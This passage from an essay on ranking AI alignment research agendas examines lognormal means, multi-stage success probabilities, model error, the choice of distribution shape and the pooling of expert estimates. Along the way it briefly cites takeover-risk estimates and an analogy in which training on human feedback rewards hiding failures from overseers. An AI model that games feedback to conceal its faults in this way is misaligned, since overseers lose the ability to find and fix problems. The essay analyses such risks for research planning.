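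When lowering the bottom of a range raises the expected value, the increase is unintended and comes entirely from the fitted shape. This is a good reason to check the upper percentiles before accepting the mean that estimation software calculates from a very wide range. For B, the lognormal's 99th percentile is 42%. A person who finds that figure absurd doesn't believe the distribution, even if they chose both ends of the range carefully.

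### Agendas with several uncertain stages

Many agendas, including ARC's, have to succeed at several stages in a row. If p is the product of the success probabilities of the stages, then ln p is the sum of their logarithms. The variances of independent quantities add, so the overall spread satisfies

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

If the stages are independent and lognormal, the overall multiplier exp(σ²/2) is the product of the stages' multipliers, so each uncertain stage widens the gap between the mean and the median. For example, with four stages that each have a median of 10% and a σ of 1 (a 90% range of about 2% to 52%), the overall median is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The overall σ is 2, so the multiplier is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 and the mean is about 0.074%.

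The 90% range of the product spans a factor of about 720. Multiplying the four low ends together and the four high ends together would give a factor of more than 500,000. That is far too wide, because four independent stages will rarely all fall near the same end of their ranges.

The clearest published example is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which estimated the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way as a product of seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears. Six of the factors had log-uniform distributions, and the fraction with life was based on a lognormal rate spread over a huge number of orders of magnitude. The mean of the product was 27 million civilisations, and the median was 0.32. The lifetime of a civilisation, which ranged from 100 years to 10 billion, alone contributes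 a gap of more than 500 times, since its median is a million years and its mean is 543 million. When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from estimates in the literature, the mean was 53 million and the median was 100.

The lognormal shortcut also works poorly in their calculation. Multiplying the medians of the seven factors gives about 2,000 civilisations, thousands of times the true median of the product. Multiplying medians gives the exact median of a product only when the factors' logarithms have symmetrical distributions, and the fraction of planets with life was either close to 1 or extremely small. Sandberg and colleagues note that a product of independent factors tends towards a lognormal as the number of factors grows, but seven were too few to smooth out one factor with two peaks. An alignment agenda with a stage that is either feasible or hopeless has the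 same problem, and few agendas have as many as seven stages.

This does not make a longer chain of stages more promising. If someone states the mean for each independent stage, multiplying those means gives the mean for the whole chain, and the uncertainty changes only the median. In a simpler example, Sandberg and colleagues multiply nine probabilities, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine means of 0.1 gives the true mean of one in a billion, but the median is about one in 11 billion. The correction of 7.4 for four stages applies only if someone has multiplied typical guesses rather than means.

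Independence is the weakest assumption in the calculation. If neural networks turn out to have understandable structure, several stages of an interpretability agenda become easier together. In the four-stage example, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of every pair of stages raises the multiplier from 7.4 to 148 and the mean from 0.074% to 1.5%, without changing the median. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) argues for positive correlation in a model that multiplies three probabilities, and considers the extreme case in which all three are equal and log-uniform between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1. The mean of their product is then about 1 in 700, compared with about 1 in 12 million for independent probabilities with the same ranges. Sandberg and colleagues found only modest effects when they tested two physical causes of correlation in their own model, so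 the size of the effect depends on what the stages have in common.

An evaluator can avoid estimating correlations by estimating each stage's chance of success given that all the earlier stages have succeeded. The product of these estimates is the mean of p, and it already accounts for the correlation. Suppose an agenda has two stages, each with a 30% chance of success if neural networks are tractable to explain and a 1% chance if they aren't, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each stage on its own has a 15.5% chance, so treating the stages as independent gives an overall probability of 2.4%. But success at the first stage would make it 97% likely that networks are tractable, which raises the second stage's chance to 29%, so the correct overall probability is 4.5%.

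## Why a wider spread moves speculative agendas up the ranking

Widening the range for an agenda raises its expected value only if the analyst keeps the median fixed. If the analyst keeps the mean fixed instead, widening the range changes the median but leaves the expected value the same. The table applies both procedures to a lognormal distribution.

| Width of the 90% range | Mean, if the median stays at 0.32% | Median, if the mean stays at 1% |
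|---|---|---|
| 1 decade | 0.40% | 0.78% |
| 2 decades | 0.84% | 0.38% |
| 3 decades | 2.9% | 0.11% |
| 4 decades | 16% | 0.02% |

Agenda A's mean success probability is 2.52%. If B's median stays at 0.32% as its range widens, B overtakes A shortly before the range reaches three orders of magnitude, but if B's mean stays at 1%, B never overtakes A.

Widening B's range from three orders of magnitude to four extends it by half an order of magnitude at each end, to between 0.003% and 32%. This raises B's mean from 2.9% to about 16%, ignoring the constraint that p cannot exceed 100%.

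Whether the mean or the median stays fixed as the spread widens depends on how the analyst built the estimate. Suppose an analyst gives an agenda a 1% chance of success, then notices that success depends on whether one claim about neural networks is true. They give the claim a 10% chance of being true, and the agenda a 10% chance of success if it is true and none if it isn't. Their belief about p is now very spread out, but its mean is still 1%, because they have only split the original figure into its parts. Suppose a second analyst says "1%, give or take a factor of 30". Software that treats this as a median and a 90% lognormal range will return a mean of 8.5%, even though the second analyst has no more evidence in the agenda's favour than the first.

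A ranking that mixes the two kinds of estimate favours the teams that happened to express their uncertainty as a multiple. A funder can catch this by also asking for a betting price. Anyone who believes B's lognormal distribution should be willing to pay $2.80 for a ticket that pays $100 if B succeeds, but many people who would describe B as "typically 0.3%, possibly as high as 10%" would probably refuse.

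### The break-even spread

If the median really is fixed, the spread that B needs follows from the formula for the lognormal mean. B ranks above A when

median of B × exp(σ²/2) > mean of A

Dividing by the median and taking logarithms gives the break-even spread:

σ = √(2 × ln(mean of A ÷ median of B))

A's mean is 7.97 times B's median, so the two agendas have equal expected value when B's σ is 2.04. At that σ, B's 90% range would span a factor of about 815, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. B's actual range spans 3.0 orders of magnitude, so B ranks narrowly above A even though its median is one-seventh of A's.

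The break-even spread grows slowly as an agenda's median falls, because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. An agenda whose median is 100 times below A's mean needs a range of 4.3 decades to break even. One whose median is 1,000 times below needs 5.3, so one extra decade of stated uncertainty can make up for a median ten times lower.

For B, the upper end of the range alone decides the comparison. If b is the 95th percentile, the lognormal mean can also be written as b × exp(σ²/2 − 1.645σ). This is smallest when σ is 1.645, where the mean is 26% of b. So a lognormal with a 95th percentile of 10% has a mean of at least 2.58%, which is more than A's. An analyst who gives a 5% credence to B's success probability exceeding 10%, and lets software fit a lognormal, will therefore rank B above A whatever lower end they choose.

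The lead is also fragile. If the 95th percentile is 8.9% instead of 10%, and the lower end stays at 0.01%, A moves back ahead. Nobody can distinguish 8.9% from 10% when judging the optimistic case for an untested research programme, so the two agendas are effectively tied.

### The chance that a pessimistic argument is wrong

B's position depends on whether its backer has good reason to put 5% of their credence above 10% when the typical value is 0.3%. One possible reason is that the arguments against speculative agendas are themselves unreliable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed this reasoning for catastrophic risks, such as the possibility that a particle collider destroys the Earth. A report that calculates a tiny probability gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall probability of an event X is

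P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

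Ord and colleagues collected evidence that flaws are common. Journals retract only about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that range is a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations.

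Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of a flaw by considering separately whether the background theory and the model built on it are each adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. Arguments against alignment agendas usually contain few calculations, so the risk comes mainly from the theory and the model. That risk is probably much higher than one in a thousand, because nobody has a tested theory of how future AI systems will work.

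*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes one such argument. A corrigible AI system lets its developers correct it. Some researchers hope that a nearly corrigible system would help its developers find its remaining faults and so improve it step by step. The essay compares this with designing a cargo ship that the builders can test only on a lake. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, but to prepare for an ocean storm the builders need a theory of what storms do to a hull. AI developers lack a comparable theory of what will happen once a system starts to do research and improve itself. The essay concludes that the step-by-step approach is "near guaranteed to fail".

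The author reached that verdict by imagining several ways an AI system might work inside. For each one, the author listed faults that every available test would miss but that would show up later, and made a gut-level estimate of how many such faults are plausible. The author acknowledges that someone hunting for faults may list many that are extremely unlikely, but may also miss real ones by thinking too much about how the system is supposed to work. A verdict reached this way could easily have a 10% chance of being wrong.

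Suppose a critic's argument puts agenda B's chance of success at 0.01%, but the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case B has a 5% chance of success. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.51%. Even if the argument implied that B was impossible, the estimate would still be 0.5% because of the second term.

This floor is 50 times the critic's figure, but only a fifth of A's mean. For B to overtake A through model error alone, it would need a 25% chance of success in the cases where the critic is wrong. Model error justifies giving B a better chance than the critic does, but on these numbers that chance is less than a fifth of the 2.87% from the lognormal.

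### What a floor does to the ranking

A's estimate also depends on an argument that might be wrong. With the same 10% chance of a flaw, and the same 5% chance of success if the argument is flawed, A's probability rises from 2.52% to 2.77%. Ord and colleagues point out that the correction matters mainly for very low estimates, and here it raises the critic's figure for B fiftyfold but A's by only a tenth. This reduces A's lead from 252 times as likely to succeed as B to about five times as likely. No correction of this form could put B ahead, because it multiplies every estimate by 0.9 and adds half a percentage point, which keeps the agendas in the same order.

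The order can change when costs differ. Suppose B costs a tenth as much as A. Before the correction, A achieves 25 times as much per dollar as B, but afterwards B achieves nearly twice as much per dollar as A. Any other cheap agenda with the same floor would also overtake A, however unpromising it seems, so when the floor dominates, the ranking depends mostly on cost.

B can overtake an equally expensive A only if the correction affects them differently. That happens if the argument against B is less reliable than the one against A, or if B would do better than A if the argument against each turned out to be wrong. B's backer has to argue for one of these, not just point out that experts make mistakes.

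Allowing for mistakes can also lower an estimate. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty might reduce a probability as easily as raise it. They reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. This reply applies to the critic's 0.01%, but not to the top of B's distribution, where values of p above 26% contribute half of the lognormal mean. An estimate that high must depend on some argument that B's method would work, and a flaw in that argument would probably lower the estimate. If the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and B would then fail, B's mean falls by 15% to 2.44%, which is less than A's.

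Another objection is that some chance of error always remains, so further argument could never settle anything. Ord and colleagues answer that an independent second argument reduces that chance. If two independent critics each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. B's floor then drops from 0.5% to 0.05%, assuming B still has a 5% chance of success if both are wrong. An agenda that several people have examined and rejected therefore has a lower floor than one that nobody has looked at closely. This is reasonable, but a funder who relied on it alone would end up preferring agendas because few people had examined them.

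In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) criticizes a similar habit in the debate over longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. He objects to defending a doubtful claim by giving it a modest probability, such as 1%, and relying on enormous stakes to keep the expected value high. His main target is the claim that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. He thinks that even 1% is unjustified without new evidence for such a claim.

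One of Thorstad's reasons is that anybody can invent more claims of the same kind. He would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Most detailed scenarios must have very low probabilities, since at most one of them can come true. He also warns that an argument gets weaker each time it relies on insisting that a probability can't be that low. If a backer of an alignment agenda defends each of three doubtful steps by saying that it must have at least a 10% chance, they have defended only a 0.1% chance overall, because the chances multiply.

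The analogy with alignment agendas is imperfect because two agendas can both succeed, so their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, and because a serious agenda comes with some account of how it would work. A funder can still check for the habit by counting expected successes. Giving B's distribution to 200 different proposals means expecting nearly six of them to reach their goals. If that seems far too many, the funder has probably been assigning the same tail to every proposal that sounds speculative.

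Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the philosophers whom Thorstad criticises, replied that he had been misread. He said he used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works and to show that calling a claim "inconclusive" does not make it safe to ignore. He also finds the idea of a coming fall in extinction risk far more credible than the carols. Both philosophers can be right. A small credence in a large success probability does matter for a ranking, as Yetter-Chappell's point implies, but someone who wants that credence to count has to give a reason for it.

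### Whether model error favours any particular agenda

Even a good reason to suspect that the pessimists are wrong may not help a funder choose between agendas. A reader of *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* agreed with most of its pessimism and thought the current path more likely than not to end in disaster. But the reader saw so much model uncertainty that fairly small, realistic changes to alignment techniques might be enough to avert it, and was working on such changes for that reason. The author replied that uncertainty about one's model may justify hope in general without justifying hope in any specific piece of work, and doubted that "mining" that uncertainty for useful actions could succeed.

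The calculation for B uses a 5% chance of success if the pessimists are wrong. Suppose that in that case one of 20 neglected approaches would work, and nobody can say which. Each then has a 5% chance, and all of them have the same floor of 0.5%. A specific reason to doubt the pessimists can raise B above the others. If their case against B depends on one claim, such as that no method can detect the structure a network acquires in training, and someone finds a weakness in that claim, B's chance of success if they are wrong might rise from 5% to 25%, which is about what it needs to overtake A. The backer of a speculative agenda should therefore be able to name the step in the pessimistic argument that they expect to fail.

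The reader answered that trying to align current kinds of AI model is not optional, because companies are building them regardless. The author dismissed this as rhetoric and asked for a comparison of how difficult each agenda is and how much it would add. But the reader's argument is relevant to adoption. Developers can apply a small change to existing training methods at once, while a new approach might require them to abandon those methods. This is a reason to expect more value from success with current kinds of model, however wide anyone's range of success probabilities is.

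The author also believed that some alignment work had done harm by reassuring people at AI companies that they were acting responsibly. If an agenda can do harm, its expected value can be negative, even though its success probability can't fall below zero.

### When success is worth more in some worlds than in others

The comparison between A and B assumes that success is always worth the same. In practice, the difficulty of alignment affects both p and the risk reduction R. The expected benefit is then

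mean of (p × R) = mean of p × mean of R + covariance of p and R

The covariance is positive if p tends to be high when R is high, and negative if p tends to be high when R is low.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives a reason to expect a strong link. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this works for alignment, humanity probably survives anyway, so research should mostly aim at the worlds where it doesn't work. It can fail because problems stop being visible. He compares training on human feedback to a software company that pays its developers for every reduction in error messages. The developers can earn the money by making the software fail silently, so the managers don't find out what needs fixing.

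Christiano sees ARC's agenda as a backup in case existing methods fail, and he argues in *Returning to ARC* that those methods would tend to fail together. Many of them adjust the details of training in the hope that a model will generalise well. If very capable models learn to do whatever is rewarded in training, no matter how developers set it up, none of those adjustments will work.

An example comparing an agenda that refines existing methods with a backup agenda shows how much this can matter. It assumes a 25% chance that existing methods break down, the middle of Christiano's 20–30% range, and uses his 20% estimate for the overall risk of an AI takeover. The other figures are invented.

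| | Existing methods hold up (75%) | Existing methods break down (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk without either agenda | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Success probability of the refinement | 3.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Success probability of the backup | 1% | 3% | 1.5% |

Suppose success removes all takeover risk. Multiplying each agenda's average success probability by the average risk gives an estimated risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points for the refinement and 0.3 for the backup. Calculating the benefit separately for each kind of world and then averaging gives 0.3 points for the refinement and 0.45 for the backup. The ranking reverses even though neither agenda's average success probability has changed, and the calculation does not depend on a heavy tail.

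With these success probabilities, the backup leads only if more than about 47% of the total takeover risk comes from worlds where existing methods fail; in the table, that share is 62.5%. Christiano doesn't say how he would divide his own 20% estimate of takeover risk. Some of it comes from developers who apply workable methods badly, and he also sees a good chance that existing methods fail but somebody finds another approach in time. Both possibilities reduce the share of risk that comes from the worlds where a backup would be most useful.

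A reader of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* objected that technical fields usually advance by trial and error, so research aimed at problems that resist it should have a lower chance of success. The example gives the backup a 3% chance in the breakdown worlds, and the backup falls behind if that chance is below 1.8%. The reader also doubted that iteration either works or fails outright, since researchers can sometimes restate a hard problem in a form that they can test on small examples.

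The value of success rises as alignment gets harder, but only up to a point. If an agenda's success halves the odds of catastrophe, a 10% risk falls by 4.7 percentage points and a 50% risk by 16.7, but a 99% risk falls by only about 1 point. When catastrophe is almost certain, a single success leaves too many other problems unsolved. Such an agenda therefore does the most good in worlds where the risk is high but catastrophe is not close to certain.

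*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* applies the reasoning about hard worlds to an extreme case. Someone who is convinced that catastrophe is close and that no near-term approach can reduce the risk should work on long projects, even if those projects will probably never be finished, because near-term work is useless by assumption. The author doesn't hold this view. A commenter doubted that anyone could justify such confidence, since so few near-term approaches have been tried.

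The argument from model error supports the commenter's view. Backers of a speculative agenda rely on it to put a floor under the agenda's chance of success, but it also puts a floor under a conventional rival's chance, which can move the rival ahead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pessimism about near-term work is mistaken, and that a near-term project has a 2% chance of success in that case. The project's overall chance is then at least 0.2%. A long project with a 5% chance of being finished in time, and a 2% chance of working if it is, has an overall chance of 0.1%.

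The top 5% of agenda B's distribution, where p averages nearly 40%, supplies 68% of the mean, so the link between p and R matters most there. If p is that high only because alignment turned out to be easy, other agendas would probably succeed too, and B's success would add less. B loses its lead over A if success in those cases is worth 18% less than elsewhere. If B is instead a backup that does well when the standard methods fail, success in those cases could be worth more than average, which would widen B's lead.

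## The limit at 100% and the shape of the tail

Agenda B's lead over agenda A comes from the top few per cent of B's distribution, but part of that tail is impossible because a lognormal can exceed 100%. On B's log scale, 100% lies 2.74 standard deviations above the median, so about 0.3% of the credence lies beyond it. These impossible values average 244% and contribute 0.75 percentage points to B's mean of 2.87%, which is 26% of the total. A's distribution puts negligible credence above 100%, which lies almost eight standard deviations above its median.

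### Two ways to remove the impossible values

An evaluator can cap the distribution by counting every value above 100% as exactly 100%, which lowers B's mean to 2.43%. Or the evaluator can discard the impossible values and scale up the credence in the rest so that it again adds up to 1, which gives B a mean of 2.13%. A's mean is 2.52%, so A ranks ahead of B under either method.

Capping favours B more than discarding does, because it leaves a 0.3% credence that B is certain to succeed, which hardly anyone believes about a research programme. Discarding lowers B's 95th percentile from 10% to 9.4%, so the distribution no longer matches the range that B's backer stated.

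Without the cap, any lognormal with a 95th percentile of 10% has a mean above A's, whatever its lower end. The cap also makes the ranking depend on the lower end. A now leads if the lower end is between about 0.0014% and 0.055%, and B's lower end of 0.01% is well inside that range.

The correction is much larger for wider ranges. If B's 90% range spans four orders of magnitude instead of three, capping lowers its mean by nearly two thirds, from about 16% to 5.6%, but B still ranks ahead of A.

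### Shapes that share the same range

Both repairs keep the lognormal shape below 100%, but B's backer stated only a range, which many other shapes also fit. *Prior Models For Positive Spaces* (Betancourt, 2025) compares three standard distributions for positive quantities: the lognormal, the gamma and the inverse gamma (the distribution of 1 divided by a gamma-distributed quantity). Betancourt adjusted each so that 1% of the probability lay below 1 and 1% lay above 10. Above 10, the inverse gamma had the heaviest tail and the gamma the lightest, with the lognormal in between. Below 1, the order was reversed.

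The behaviour beyond the thresholds matters a great deal in the comparison of A and B, though Betancourt notes that it rarely matters much in practice. The table shows each shape fitted to both agendas, with 5% of the credence below the stated range and 5% above it. The beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1, replaces the gamma.

| Shape | Median of B | Average p in B's top 5% | Mean of B | Mean of A |
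|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, uncapped | 0.32% | 39% | 2.87% | 2.52% |
| Lognormal, capped | 0.32% | 30% | 2.43% | 2.52% |
| Logit-normal | 0.33% | 23% | 2.15% | 2.53% |
| Log-uniform | 0.32% | 12% | 1.91% | 2.55% |
| Beta | 1.2% | 14% | 2.62% | 2.68% |
| Inverse gamma, capped | 0.08% | 53% | 3.13% | 2.39% |

A's mean varies by less than 0.3 percentage points across the six rows, while B's varies by more than 1.2 points. Among the four shapes that put B's median near 0.32%, B leads only under the uncapped lognormal, the only one of the four that allows probabilities above 100%.

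The logit-normal is probably the best default of the four. It is a normal distribution over the log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). When p is small, the odds are almost equal to p, so over most of B's range the logit-normal is nearly identical to the lognormal. The two differ near the top, because the odds can grow without limit while p approaches 100%. B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 208% under the uncapped lognormal and 71% under the logit-normal.

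The beta distribution is a common choice for this kind of quantity. Guesstimate's *Distributions*, part of the estimation software's documentation, lists it as the one for proportions and percentages. A numerical search for the two shape parameters that fit B's range gives about 0.49 and 18.3. The resulting mean of 2.62% is higher than A's lognormal mean but lower than A's beta mean. So an evaluator who fits a beta to B and leaves A as a lognormal will rank B first, but one who fits a beta to both will rank A first.

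B's high mean under the beta comes from the middle of the distribution, not from the tail, where p averages only 14%. The beta's median is 1.2%, nearly four times the 0.32% that B's backer would call typical. The inverse gamma's median is too low, at 0.08%, and its tail is much heavier. Someone who is confident about the typical value as well as the two ends of the range can reject both shapes.

Some software accepts all three numbers. Analytica's *UncertainLMH distribution* fits a smooth curve through a low value, a median and a high value, and lets the user set lower and upper limits, which for p would be 0 and 100%. This is better than fitting a lognormal to two percentiles, but the three numbers still don't determine where the credence above the 95th percentile lies, and that depends on the formula for the curve.

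### Quantities without an upper limit

Without the cap, the inverse gamma fitted to B has an infinite mean. Its upper tail follows a power law, so the chance of exceeding a large value x is proportional to x to the power −α. The mean is finite only if α is greater than 1, and B's range implies an α of about 0.5. At that α, doubling x cuts the chance of exceeding it by only 29%, which is too little to offset the doubled value. Capping p at 100% reduces the mean to 3.13%.

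*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how this difficulty can arise for a quantity with no natural limit, in this case future consumption after climate damage. Suppose economists know the average growth of consumption but must estimate its variability from a limited number of observations. Even if growth follows a normal distribution, their forecast has power-law tails, because no finite set of data rules out a much larger variability. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially with the size of the loss, measured on a log scale. It rises faster than the probability of the loss falls, so the expected value is infinite. Weitzman calls this result the "dismal theorem". Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the expected value finite, but it then depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows how to choose.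 Weitzman derives his minimum from the value people place on avoiding death, and gets 1% of present consumption if that value is 100 times a person's consumption and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times.

Economists dispute how often the theorem applies. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts the point about choosing distributions but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty don't meet. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimated how heavy the tails are in three widely used models of the cost of carbon emissions. The results from two models did not support the theorem, while those from the third supported it for low discount rates and most of the statistical estimators.

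A success probability avoids the worst of this problem because it is by definition at most 100%. However heavy the tail, the top 5% of credence can add at most 5 percentage points to the mean. The reduction in catastrophic risk, R, has a natural limit for the same reason. But the number of future lives has no obvious limit, so measuring the benefit of success in future lives can bring back Weitzman's difficulty.

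### Bounds that hold for any shape

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya argue in *Whereof one cannot speak* that an analyst who doesn't know the shape of a distribution should avoid choosing one by default. By convention, an analyst who knows only the minimum and maximum uses a uniform distribution, since there is no reason to favour any value in between. Ferson and colleagues object that not knowing the relative probabilities is different from knowing that they are equal. They propose keeping every distribution that fits the known facts and calculating how much the results can vary across them. Known percentiles narrow the possibilities considerably, because every remaining distribution has to match them.

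*Generalized Chebychev Inequalities* deals with the same problem in decision analysis: its framework gives bounds on an expected value when the analyst knows only a few percentiles. For p, the calculation needs nothing more than multiplication. The 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the credence into four blocks, of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The mean is lowest when each block sits at the bottom of its interval and highest when each sits at the top:

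lowest mean = 0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × p₅ + 0.45 × p₅₀ + 0.05 × p₉₅

highest mean = 0.05 × p₅ + 0.45 × p₅₀ + 0.45 × p₉₅ + 0.05 × 1

where p₅, p₅₀ and p₉₅ are the three percentiles. B's mean can therefore lie anywhere from 0.65% to 9.6%, and A's anywhere from 1.7% to 8.3%. The two intervals overlap so much that the percentiles alone cannot rank the agendas. Even A, with its narrow 90% range, could have a mean of 8.3% if its top 5% consisted of certain success.

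The extreme cases are not believable. B's mean reaches 9.6% only if its backer assigns 45% credence to p being almost exactly 10% and 5% to B being certain to succeed. The bounds are still useful because they show where information is missing. Each block's contribution to the gap between the highest and lowest means is its credence times the width of its interval. For B, the top 5% contributes 4.5 percentage points, the block between the median and the 95th percentile contributes 4.4, and everything below the median contributes less than 0.2.

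More percentiles reduce the gap between the bounds. If B's backer adds a 75th percentile of 1.3% and a 99th percentile of 30%, the bounds narrow to 1.0% and 4.7%. A's lognormal mean of 2.52% still falls between them. The largest part of the remaining gap, 1.7 points, comes from between the 75th and 95th percentiles, so asking for the 90th percentile next would be more useful than asking about the pessimistic half of the distribution.

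Ferson and colleagues also derive bounds on the percentiles from a known mean. They argue that the credence on either side of the mean has to balance. Since p cannot be negative, the credence at or above a value x is at most the mean divided by x. Suppose the 0.32% that B's backer calls typical is a betting price, and so a mean. Then at most 3.2% of the credence can lie above 10%, whatever the distribution's shape. The stated range puts 5% there, so the backer has to revise either the price or the range.

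### A small credence in a high success probability

A backer's belief can put B ahead of A without changing the stated range much. Take the logit-normal, under which B's mean is 2.15% and A leads. Suppose the backer now gives 1% credence to a scenario in which B has a 50% chance of success, and spreads the other 99% as before. The new mean is

0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2.15% ≈ 2.6%

which is higher than A's 2.53%. Meanwhile, B's median moves only from 0.33% to 0.34%, and its 95th percentile from 10% to about 12%. Few people could tell the two distributions apart by asking themselves for a low, a typical and a high value.

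A credence of only about 0.8% in the scenario makes the agendas level. That rises to about 2.2% if the scenario's chance of success is 20% instead of 50%. Adding the same scenario to A's distribution at 1% credence would raise A's mean to 3.0% and restore its lead.

A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is therefore a poor way to record the belief that matters most here. An evaluator can instead ask whether some discovery would make B more likely than not to succeed, and how likely that discovery is. The answer may be very uncertain, but other people can examine it. Software that fits a curve to the range assigns a probability to such cases without anyone having considered them.

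### Checking whether the ranking depends on the tail

Ferson and colleagues warn that testing every combination of assumptions becomes unmanageable when many inputs are uncertain. But an evaluator comparing two success probabilities can do most of this testing by varying the distribution's shape, its 95th percentile, and the average value of p within the top 5%.

The first two are best varied together. In the table below, each shape applies to both agendas, and B's 5th percentile stays at 0.01%.

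| Shape | 95th percentile at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| Lognormal, uncapped | 8.9% |
| Beta | 10.2% |
| Lognormal, capped | 10.4% |
| Logit-normal | 12.1% |
| Log-uniform | 13.7% |

The capped inverse gamma would put the crossing point at about 6%, but only because it assumes a median far below the one B's backer had in mind. The other five crossing points lie within a factor of 1.6 of one another. B's stated 95th percentile of 10% falls within their range, so the ranking depends on the shape. If it were 3% or 30% instead, all five shapes would give the same ranking.

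Since 10% is so close to the crossing points, the average within the top 5% needs a direct estimate. The evaluator can ask the backer to imagine learning that B is in the top 5% of their own distribution, and then to state a single chance of success. Multiplying the answer by 0.05 gives the tail's contribution to the mean. The rest of the distribution is much less controversial, and for B it contributes 0.93 percentage points under the lognormal and 0.97 under the logit-normal.

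The next table uses the lognormal for everything below the 95th percentile and compares B with A's mean of 2.52%.

| 95th percentile of B | Average p in the top 5% at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 15% | 25% |
| 20% | B leads at any value |

If the 95th percentile is 5%, B needs p to average 40% above that percentile, which implies that its backer expects either little chance of success or a very good one. If it is 20%, B is ahead even if p never exceeds 20%. The shape of the tail matters most between these cases. At the stated 10%, the required average is 32%, slightly above the 30% given by the capped lognormal and well above the 23% given by the logit-normal.

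An evaluator who publishes the ranking should state which choices reverse it. When B's 95th percentile is 10%, A leads under the capped lognormal, the logit-normal, the log-uniform and the beta, while B leads under the uncapped lognormal. B leads under all five shapes if its 95th percentile is above about 14%. If the 95th percentile stays at 10%, B's backer can still justify ranking it first by defending an average success probability of at least 32% for the most promising 5% of cases.

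## Combining experts who disagree by orders of magnitude

A funder may have only a few other people's estimates and no distribution of their own. If an agenda's director puts its chance of success at 10% and a critic puts it at 0.01%, the ordinary average is 5.0%, about twice agenda A's mean of 2.52%. Another common method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 0.33%, less than a seventh of A's mean.

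### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts. The main alternative, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n experts together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues for the arithmetic mean, considers a listener who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%, so the choice hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when experts disagree by orders of magnitude, as in these invented panels of four.

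| Four experts' estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 7.8% | 0.45% |
| 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 30% | 7.8% | 0.14% |
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 60% | 15.3% | 0.62% |

If the most pessimistic expert lowers their estimate by a factor of 100, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by two thirds. If the most optimistic expert doubles their estimate, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles and the geometric mean rises by about a third.

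The geometric method uses odds because the geometric means of probabilities for success and failure may not add up to 100%. If one expert puts the chance of success at 1% and another at 99%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 9.9% for success and also 9.9% for failure. The geometric mean of their odds gives 50% for both.

This choice is closely related to the choice between mean and median for one person's belief. If that belief follows a logit-normal distribution, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds exactly to the median. The geometric mean over the whole distribution for each example agenda gives 2.3% for A and 0.33% for B, and the upper tail loses nearly all its influence. A funder who pools estimates this way is in effect ranking speculative agendas by their typical values.

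### One survey, three answers

The most detailed worked example, the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, is about the probability of an AI catastrophe rather than the success of an agenda. Its statistics are still relevant, because both probabilities come from multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. The Fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), and it gave 3% as an example of a figure that would change its plans substantially.

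The essay used a six-step model from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step, given that AGI exists | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI systems | 97.2% |
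| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
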